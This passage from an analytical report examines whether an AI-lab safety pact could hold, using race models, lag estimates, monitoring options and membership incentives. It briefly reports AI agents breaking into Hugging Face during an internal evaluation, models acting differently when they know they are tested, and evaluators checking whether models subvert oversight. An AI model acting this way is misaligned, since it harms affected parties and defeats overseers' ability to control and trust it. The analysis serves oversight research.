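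Gan calls these inputs illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% is an assumption, because Gan sets κ at whatever value makes three labs choose it. If κ were half as large, the labs would spend only 8% on research, and if it were twice as large, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows. Changing the prize share from 0.50 to 0.25 or 0.75 has almost the same effect. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a lab would need a benefit of 1.7% a month before it slowed down, which is still about seven times what a common rule needs. The exact research shares therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between what one lab needs and what a common rule needs is much more robust.

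### More labs, and one that holds back

Each additional lab raises the hurdle.

| Number of labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Adding a fifth lab has no further effect because the labs have already reached the 95% ceiling. The table assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same as labs join. If each new lab adds to the total danger, labs may respond to a newcomer by spending less on research, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

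If one of three labs adopts the common rule alone and cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. Each rival now has a better chance at the prize, which gives it more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make another month's lead worth more. Gan shows that a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if Π/*B* is larger than *N*(*N* − 2), and makes them speed up if it is smaller. For rivals to slow down, the prize has to be worth more than 3 times *B* with three labs and more than 8 times *B* with four. The main case has three labs and a prize worth exactly 3 times *B*, so a small delay by one lab doesn't change its rivals' speed.

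In a more optimistic model by three economists, if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off (UChicago Harris, 2026). Gan's result suggests that this response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs, and may be too weak to replace a pact.

### One outsider or two

Gan reports what happens when one lab holds back and two do not. The same formulas cover a pact of two labs with a third outside. If the two members keep spending 0.06% of their compute on research, the outsider's best choice is to spend only about 4%. At that speed it already has almost a 90% chance of winning the prize, so going faster would add danger for little extra reward.

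| Who keeps to the common rule | Research share of the other labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | – | 6% |
| Two, with one outside | about 4% | about 17% |
| One, with two outside | 35% | 57% |
| None | 50% | 75% |

A second outsider does much more damage to a pact than the first, because the two then race each other. A pact may therefore still be worth having if it leaves out one lab but achieve little if it leaves out two. This assumes that the lone outsider believes in the danger as much as the members do and is confident that they will stay slow. An outsider that thought the risk was negligible would go as fast as it could.

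The lone outsider also does well, with an expected payoff of about 2.7 times *B*, compared with 1.6 if it joined and 0.5 if all three raced. The two members expect about 0.8 each. That is still better than a race, so, as in the treaty models, they can't credibly threaten to abandon the pact if the third lab stays out.

### Why a pledge fails in one model and holds in another

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not last, but Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms can keep pacing without outside enforcement. The main difference is whether labs can respond to one another.

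In Gan's model, each lab fixes its research share once for the whole takeoff period. Under the common rule, each lab expects about 1.6 times *B*. If one lab goes back to 50% while the others stay slow, it expects about 2.2 times *B*. Because the others can't respond, the lab gains by breaking the pledge, and the pledge collapses.

If the other two labs could notice the breach and return to 50% at once, all three would be racing again and each would expect about 0.5, so no lab would break the pledge. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can react at once, and contrast them with the firms in earlier AI race models, which make "once-and-for-all decisions".

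Real labs fall somewhere between these two cases. They can move computing power from one project to another quickly, but they can't see how much their rivals spend on research. The longer a lab can hide a change of plan, the closer the industry is to Gan's case.

### How long a lead lasts

The labs in Gan's model start level, but most of the outsiders that worry Amodei are behind. Suppose an outsider is four months behind and develops at full speed, while the members of a pact slow to half speed. The gap then closes by half a month every month, and the outsider draws level after eight months. In general, the time to catch up is the lead divided by the difference in speed.

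| Members' lead | Time until an outsider catches up if members go at three-quarters speed | At half speed | If members pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 16 months | 8 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't increase the total delay. Eight months at half speed leaves the frontier four months behind where it would have been, and so does 16 months at three-quarters speed. If an outsider continues at full speed, the total delay can't exceed the members' lead, as Amodei argues, so the members can only choose when to use that lead.

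In Gan's model, halving a lab's research compute slows it by much less than half. Cutting research from 50% of compute to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 22.1, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. A pact that halved its members' research compute would therefore use up about four months of their lead over the whole period.

### How far behind the outsiders are

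Most estimates of the lag compare the best closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so the estimates also indicate roughly how far behind China is.

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. It was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

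Other estimates from 2026 are mostly longer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in an April test. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives a shorter figure, putting Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind on December 3.

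The gap between open-weight and frontier models seems to have narrowed on hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also warns that the result doesn't carry over to other capabilities.

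These numbers probably understate the members' lead. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would raise Epoch AI's four months to nearly eight, close to CAISI's figure. Some private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, because they run open models through third-party providers that degrade them. Closed labs also keep some of their best models unreleased.

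But the relevant lead is over the nearest outsider, which need not be a Chinese company. Amazon did not sign the White House Accord, and Raschka puts its open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier. If one of today's leading American labs refused to join a pact, its members' lead might be only a few weeks.

The members would also have to agree that their lead was large enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US should be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the fear of losing to China responds more to perceived threats than to benchmarks. If so, better measurements of the lead would not be enough to make members comfortable slowing down.

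### Would followers slow down too?

Many outsiders seem to rely on the leaders, so they might slow down too if the members did. The catch-up arithmetic assumes that they would keep going at full speed.

Outsiders rely partly on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Suppose a fraction *c* of an outsider's progress comes from copying the frontier, and this part slows in proportion when the frontier does. If *c* is one half and the members go at half speed, the outsider goes at three-quarters speed and needs 16 months to close a four-month gap instead of eight. The total delay the pact can achieve is the lead divided by (1 − *c*), so it doubles from four months to eight. If all of the outsider's progress came from copying, it would never catch up.

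Nobody has measured *c*, but there is some evidence that it is well above zero. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as US companies make distillation harder and US rules restrict chip rentals in Asian data centres. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation would explain the gap if it transfers general ability better than specialised skills, but a shortage of chips could also explain it.

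80,000 Hours cites China's dependence on American chips and models to answer the claim that the US can't slow down because China would catch up. This argument is strongest against the worry that China would overtake the US. An outsider that has caught up has nothing left to copy and must make its own discoveries, and the US has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Pact members worried about being overtaken by Chinese labs therefore have more room to slow down than the table of leads suggests.

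The reply is much weaker against a rich American outsider with its own chips. It also doesn't help with the commercial problem, since an outsider that only matches the members can still take their customers.

It is less clear how much danger an outsider adds if it has only caught up with the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it adds none, because only the most capable lab creates risk. In Gan's model every lab adds danger, so followers increase the risk even if they never lead.

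### New companies, former staff and open weights

A pact can also weaken because the number of developers grows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Each firm wants to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a catastrophe harms all of them. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed and a smaller share to safety. Gan gets a similar result in a model where each new lab adds its own computing power to the total.

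Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and competition has pushed the chance of catastrophe to 60%. The winner's expected payoff is −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets a rival win has an expected payoff of −60, so it keeps racing. A pact that stopped the race would then be worth more to every firm than winning it, which makes joining easier to justify, but each firm would still gain by racing if it thought the others would race anyway.

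In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms they also lower the chance that it ends in catastrophe, because firms spend part of them on safety. Simply restricting resources can therefore raise that risk. A new entrant doesn't have to weaken a pact either. According to UChicago Harris, the economists see merit in a publicly funded developer that puts safety ahead of speed, since it could encourage private rivals to be more careful.

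Some newcomers will be people who already know how frontier models work. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati have since left OpenAI to found companies of their own. A pact could lead to more departures like these, because researchers who disagree with the slowdown could leave to work somewhere faster. They would take their knowledge but not their employer's chips. Anthropic needed about three years and billions of dollars from Amazon and Google before its models matched OpenAI's best public ones.

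Open-weight releases lower the cost of entry more than departing staff do, because a newcomer can build on a finished model instead of training one from scratch. The developer can't withdraw the weights afterwards, as AISI stresses, so no later pact could undo the release. Some likely members publish weights themselves. Epoch AI's list of open-weight models includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4. A pact that limited training but let its members publish strong models would help the members' competitors.

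Gan reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that if every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the speed of the common rule without any agreement. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no race for the prize. Each lab's research would also advance every lab's models, so each lab would bear the full danger its work created.

This describes a much more complete kind of openness than releasing weights. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long, and labs could also keep their best research private. With Gan's value of κ, a four-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.35. Gan holds the number of labs fixed and leaves out foreign rivals, the two things that open release would probably change most.

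### Does a pact attract its own competitors?

The high prices that cartels achieve draw in new firms, and a safety pact could also attract new entrants. The slower its members go, the more customers and investors will want a faster alternative, and the easier it is for a newcomer to take the lead.

The earlier payoffs illustrate how strong this pull could be. A third lab expects about 0.5*B* if it joins two others in a race, and about 2.7*B* if the other two are pacing. A company that had to spend *B* to enter would therefore expect to lose money in the race and make a good profit under the pact.

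The pull is probably weaker in practice, because Gan's third lab starts level with the others and has as much computing power, which few companies could manage. Even established Chinese developers are short of chips and money. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, delayed releases because it had less access to chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. However, American chip rules have left spare capacity in Asian data centres, which newcomers from other countries could rent.

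Scarce computing power protects a pact less well against companies that are content to follow the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computation to train as OpenAI's GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out just under six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Getting close to the frontier therefore takes much less computation than leading it.

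Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments without taking the risk themselves. A pact might encourage this, because its members would spend more on finding out what is safe, and newcomers could enter later with better information and lower costs.

Which competitors threaten a pact therefore depends on how long it is meant to last. A company that took as long as Anthropic to reach the frontier would be no threat to a one-year pact, where the main danger comes from existing developers a few months behind. Members of a pact meant to last five years would have to plan for competitors that don't exist yet.

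## What monitoring would a pact need?

A developer gains more from a secret breach the longer it stays hidden. The required speed and accuracy of monitoring depend on how much danger the pact's members think they face.

### How quickly rivals must find out

In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms start level and develop at the safety speed *g*. Each firm keeps a new capability secret for a fixed time *L*, then deploys it, begins to earn from it and reveals it to the rival. Only deployed models create danger. A firm that breaks the pact races at the top speed of 1 while its rival still develops at *g*, so it leads by (1 − *g*)*L* when the rival notices. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

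The two cutoffs from their main theorem still apply. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing fails no matter how short the lag is. If the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, pacing can survive any lag. In between, pacing survives only up to a critical lag.

Take the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5) with a constant hazard λ above the safety threshold. Relative to current profit, pacing is worth 0.4, and a secret breach is worth

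1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

The critical lag is the *L* at which the two are equal.

| Hazard λ | Chance that a race brings disaster within one time unit | Longest lag the pact survives | The same lag if one unit is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Under 39% | None | None |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.09 units | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.20 units | 2.4 months |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.61 units | 7 months |
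| 1 or more | 63% or more | Any | Any |

Labs have to detect a breach faster if they are less afraid of a race. At a hazard of 0.9, the race that follows a breach is so dangerous that a lab would be worse off for cheating even if it raced in secret for seven months. At 0.6 the race is less dangerous, and a secret start of five weeks is enough to make cheating worthwhile. If two labs disagree about the hazard, the monitoring has to be fast enough to deter the less worried one.

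The lags in months shown in the table depend on how fast the industry moves. If one unit of time is a year, a mutual race multiplies each firm's profit by about 2.7 a year. If every rate in the example were a tenth as large, each tolerable lag would be ten times as long. More patient firms can also tolerate longer lags. With a discount rate of 1.5 instead of 3, the three lags rise to 0.21, 0.47 and 1.4 units.

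Fudenberg and Koh leave out two features of real labs that would change these limits. They assume a hidden model is harmless until its owner deploys it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation. If hidden models are dangerous before deployment, secret racing is less attractive. They also assume a hidden model brings its owner no benefit before deployment, whereas a real lab could use it to speed up its own research, which makes secret racing more attractive. Fast detection does not guarantee restraint, because mutual racing remains a Nash equilibrium however short the detection lag.

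### Proving that a lab has slowed down

A lab that slows down also needs its rivals to know that it has. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each develop at full speed until they stop for good. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped first falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still making progress.

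In their example the hazard is 1 per unit of time. If the news takes more than 15 units to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until a disaster happens. If it arrives faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. With a hazard of 0.6, the same formula gives a limit of 7 units, so here too the news must arrive faster when the danger is smaller. The limits are this long because racing forever is worth only about an eighth as much as stopping together.

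Even when detection is fast, each firm would rather stop second, so both delay stopping for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that this delay shrinks in proportion to the detection lag.

Faster news can also do harm when trust is low. If each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, the two could still agree to stop on a common date, but each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. The faster that proof arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting for it. In the example, a firm that thinks its rival is 8% likely to be reasonable will stop on the common date if news takes more than about 2.3 units on average. If news is faster than that, the firm prefers to wait for proof, and the agreement fails. When the average delay is below about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the race ends anyway.

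This is probably a minor worry for a safety pact. With these numbers, it arises only when a firm puts the chance that its rival is reasonable between about 7% and 12%. It also requires that stopping be permanent. A real lab that paused and found its rival still racing could start again, and would lose only the time in between.

### When the signal may be wrong

In both models the news may be late but is never false. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), by Edward Green and Robert Porter, allows for false signals. Members of its cartel see the market price but not one another's sales, so they cannot tell whether a low price means that someone cheated or that demand was weak. They therefore fight a price war of fixed length whenever the price falls below an agreed level. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and the members know that every price war is the result of weak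 demand. They fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they stopped.

A safety pact with unreliable monitoring would have the same problem. In the earlier example, a lab earns 10 a month if all comply, 16 if it alone races and 4 if everyone races, with a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose a monthly check raises an alarm half the time when a lab cheats, and sometimes when nobody does. After an alarm, all the labs race for a fixed period and then return to the pact.

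| Chance of a false alarm in an honest month | Shortest race that deters cheating | Share of the time that honest labs spend racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 months | 3% |
| 5% | 3 months | 13% |
| 10% | 4 months | 29% |
| 20% | 11 months | 69% |
| 25% | No length is enough | – |

With these payoffs, this kind of punishment can work only if an alarm is more than twice as likely after a breach as after honest conduct. Each of these races would also expose everyone to the danger the pact was meant to reduce.

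Inspection is a better response to an ambiguous signal than immediate racing. If each alarm first led to an inspection that confirmed every real breach and cleared nine out of ten wrongly flagged labs, a false-alarm rate of 20% would fall to 2%. Honest labs would then spend 6% of their time racing instead of 69%. A pact therefore needs an agreed right to inspect more than it needs a sensitive alarm.

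Capability tests can be too noisy to show whether a model is within a pact's limit. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three incompatible results. If a pact's limit had fallen between them, the model would have passed on one result and failed on another. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and OpenAI have also found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated.

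Outside testers also have had little time with recent models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, reports that METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the nonprofit SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing this quickly meets the strictest lag in the table above, but only by leaving little time to check a surprising result.

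Surveys of a lab's own staff are no better. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that automated research posed little risk, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the company's model. METR judged that the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers from such surveys.

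### What a monitor could look at

A pact on the pace of development could rely on any of five signals, which differ in who can see them and how easily a lab could hide the truth.

| Signal | Who can see it | How soon | Easiest evasion | What a check would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | Chip sellers and cloud providers see the total, and only the lab sees how it divides it | Days from usage logs, months from sales records | Label research as customer service, or rent chips through another company | Research priorities and the size of the product business |
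| Large training runs | The lab and the data-centre operator | Days to weeks | Split one run across several sites | Model size and training methods |
| Internal deployment | Staff only | At once for staff, months for anyone else | Limit the model to a small team | How much AI speeds up the lab's own research |
| Safety spending | The lab's accountants | Quarterly | Relabel product work as safety work | Very little |
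| Test results | Whoever runs the test | One to two weeks | Test a weaker version, or train the model for the test | How capable the unreleased model is |

Research compute is probably the best of these to monitor for a pacing pact, because a lab cannot race for long without it. It also changes before capability does, so it gives earlier warning than a test. But a lab that serves millions of customers has plenty of chips it could divert to research, and an outsider who knows only its total number of chips cannot tell whether it has done so.

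Training runs are harder to hide, although they are becoming easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes exempting data centres whose chips are too few or too weak for a large run, which inspectors could confirm by counting the chips. But progress in distributed training may let a developer combine many small clusters into one large run. Chips sold for inference (running a finished model) are no safer to exempt, because current ones can still train models reasonably well.

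If AI systems are starting to do AI research, internal deployment matters most, but outsiders see it least. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim, but OpenAI's rivals would not have seen most of those incidents.

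Rivals learn the least from safety spending. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but a rival can't tell from this how carefully Anthropic will treat its next model.

### Embedded evaluators so far

Outside evaluators working inside a lab with roughly an employee's access could see all five signals. A lab could also trust them with secrets it would never show a competitor, much as some cartels hired an outside firm to check members' sales. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators would shorten or remove the lag between internal progress and its discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in such evaluators in September 2026, and according to the Los Angeles Times, the evaluators were to have offices, access badges and company laptops.

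Anthropic's arrangement comes close to that promise. In October it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

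Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who replied that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Banks have whole teams of examiners, and Krell expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is probably right about a broad audit, but six people might manage the much smaller job of checking whether a lab has stayed under an agreed limit on research compute.

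Anthropic's other evaluator has a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. A rival deciding whether to keep pacing would have good reason to discount a clean report on Anthropic from a company that sells Anthropic's products.

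OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and gave them narrower tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
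| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of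 the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

The terms do protect the assessors' right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something Apollo heard from staff, Apollo can report the refusal. Rivals can treat a refusal as a warning, so refusing hurts OpenAI, though less than the finding itself might.

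For a pact, the more serious gap is in what the assessors look for. They study whether OpenAI's models are safe, but Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. None of them measures how fast it is developing either, so a rival could read all four reports and still not know whether OpenAI was pacing its development.

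The reports would also arrive late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on October 20 and November 5, and its review of the February report in May. These gaps of roughly two to three months are about as long as the pact in the example can tolerate at a hazard of 0.7, and two or three times too long at 0.6. The evaluators know their findings much sooner, so a pact could let them tell every member within days whether a lab had kept to the limit, and leave the full report for later.

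### Audits, chip records, hardware and staff

Some checks don't need inspectors permanently based at the labs. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from the AI agents they were using internally. METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and thanked the companies for more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Because one organisation assessed all four rivals in the same period, the results were easier to compare than the labs' own reports. METR tentatively planned a repeat for late 2026. An audit about every nine months would catch a gradual departure from a pact but not a rapid one.

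Visits that follow an incident are even slower and depend on the lab's goodwill. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in initially got two days on site, and eventually six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A pact would have to set the terms of access before an incident.

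Records from chip suppliers and cloud companies are helpful because the lab being checked doesn't write them. They could show that a member had bought far more chips than it declared, but not what the chips were doing, and they would miss chips that a lab rented through another company. They are most useful as a check on the totals that a lab gives its evaluators.

Hardware could eventually replace some of this trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor that makes it possible to verify what the chip has done or will do. A lab could then prove that its chips had not been used in any training run above an agreed size, without showing anyone the model.

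The scheme depends on nobody corrupting the chips during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in every thousand, their chance of finding at least one corrupted chip is about 10% when there are 100 corrupted chips, 63% when there are 1,000 and 95% when there are 3,000. This protects a limit on training fairly well, because a secret training run needs many corrupted chips. It protects much less well against theft of a finished model, for which one chip may be enough.

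Rivals also have to trust the design. If two blocs don't trust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each build its own processor and that the chip lock itself whenever the two processors disagree. They think this might raise the cost of the security features from about 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The larger obstacle is the existing powerful chips that lack such a processor, which somebody would have to register and monitor. A pact signed in the next year or two could not rely on this hardware, but it might suit a later agreement that included Chinese developers, since American evaluators are unlikely to be allowed to visit them.

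Until such hardware exists, governments would need cruder methods. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for in-person inspections and for limits on the connections between chips, so that they can run models but not train large ones. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not confirm were in compliance. Few companies would accept such terms voluntarily, because the chips that train models can also serve paying customers.

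Staff are the easiest source of information to use, and in some ways the best, because they see internal deployments as they happen and know when a project's label is misleading. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. If an unapproved employee approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to keep quiet.

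Whistleblowers also raise false alarms, because an employee may misunderstand a project after seeing only part of it, or may have a grievance. Their reports are still a good reason to look again, since an embedded evaluator can check a tip within days. A pact could protect staff who take concerns to the evaluator instead of the press. This would keep the lab's secrets while giving its rivals some assurance that a secret race, which dozens of people would have to know about, would not stay hidden for long.

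### When knowing more makes things worse

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents one of the best-known models of an AI race. In their model, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own, which seems to be a reason against all this monitoring.

In one model of an AI race, each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. In an example with two teams, each has a capability between 0 and 2 and cares only about winning without a disaster.

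| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing about either capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

If neither team knows where it stands, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by too little to be worth the extra risk, so both choose full safety. If both capabilities are known and the gap is 0.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3, because otherwise the team behind could win by cutting its own safety far enough. The chance of disaster is then 70%. A leader can be completely safe without being overtaken only if it is at least 1 ahead.

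Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result depends on each team choosing only once, like the labs in Gan's model. A team can use what it learns to work out how much safety it must sacrifice, but not to respond to a breach. A pact requires parties that respond to each other, so the result is not a reason to pace without monitoring, and applies instead to labs that have no pact or whose pact has just collapsed.

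Monitors should tell rivals whether a lab has kept to the agreed limit without revealing how far ahead or behind it is. In a close race, labs that knew the gap could work out how little extra risk it would take to win. An evaluator could certify each month that a lab had stayed under its limit on research compute without disclosing what its unreleased models can do. Public benchmarks already show roughly where the labs stand, but only for released models.

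## Which rewards and penalties could hold a larger pact together?

Monitoring can catch a member that cheats, but it doesn't give a lab that never signed a reason to join. That reason has to be something the lab would lose by staying out.

### A benefit reserved for members

In the standard treaty example, a lab gains 7.5 by leaving a full-strength pact of six. If membership also brings a benefit *b* that outsiders cannot get, a departing member loses *b*, so the pact holds if *b* is at least as large as the member's gain from leaving.

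The benefit can be much smaller if the pact also asks for slightly less restraint.

| Strength of a six-lab pact | Share of the full gain | Member benefit needed to keep all six |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 72% | None |
| 75% | 91% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 99% | 5.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 7.5 |

A pact at three-quarters strength is a much better target than a perfect one, because securing the last 9% of the gain triples the required benefit.

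Some benefits grow with membership. If each lab contributes something worth *v* to every other member, a pact of six needs a *v* of only 1.5 to hold together, because a lab that leaves loses five contributions.

A penalty on outsiders has the same effect on the decision to join as a reward for members, since only the difference between being inside and outside matters. But members will not always be willing to impose the penalty.

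The threat of losing *b* also helps compliance. In the earlier example, with monthly payoffs of 10, 16 and 4 and a four-month delay, a benefit worth 2 a month modestly lowers the required discount factor, from 0.84 to 0.81. If expulsion were the only punishment and the other labs kept pacing, the benefit would have to be worth about 6.2 a month, slightly more than the monthly gain from cheating.

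### Climate clubs and the ozone treaty

The economist William Nordhaus applied this idea to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10% in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no stable coalition cut emissions much more than its members would have done alone. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not bring them all in. As in the six-lab example, a deeper agreement needs a larger penalty.

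The tariff does not depend on how much carbon an import contains. Nordhaus argued that a tariff on carbon content would be complicated and would affect too small a share of an outsider's emissions to change its decision to stay out. A low general tariff also tends to benefit the countries that impose it, because foreign suppliers absorb part of the cost. This makes the threat of a tariff more believable than a threat to pollute more or to resume a race. The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and the scheme would require changes to trade law.

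Before Nordhaus proposed his club, the Montreal Protocol had already banned trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and some products containing them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that the ban both stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty and made joining worthwhile once enough others had joined, so the threat worked and members rarely had to carry it out.

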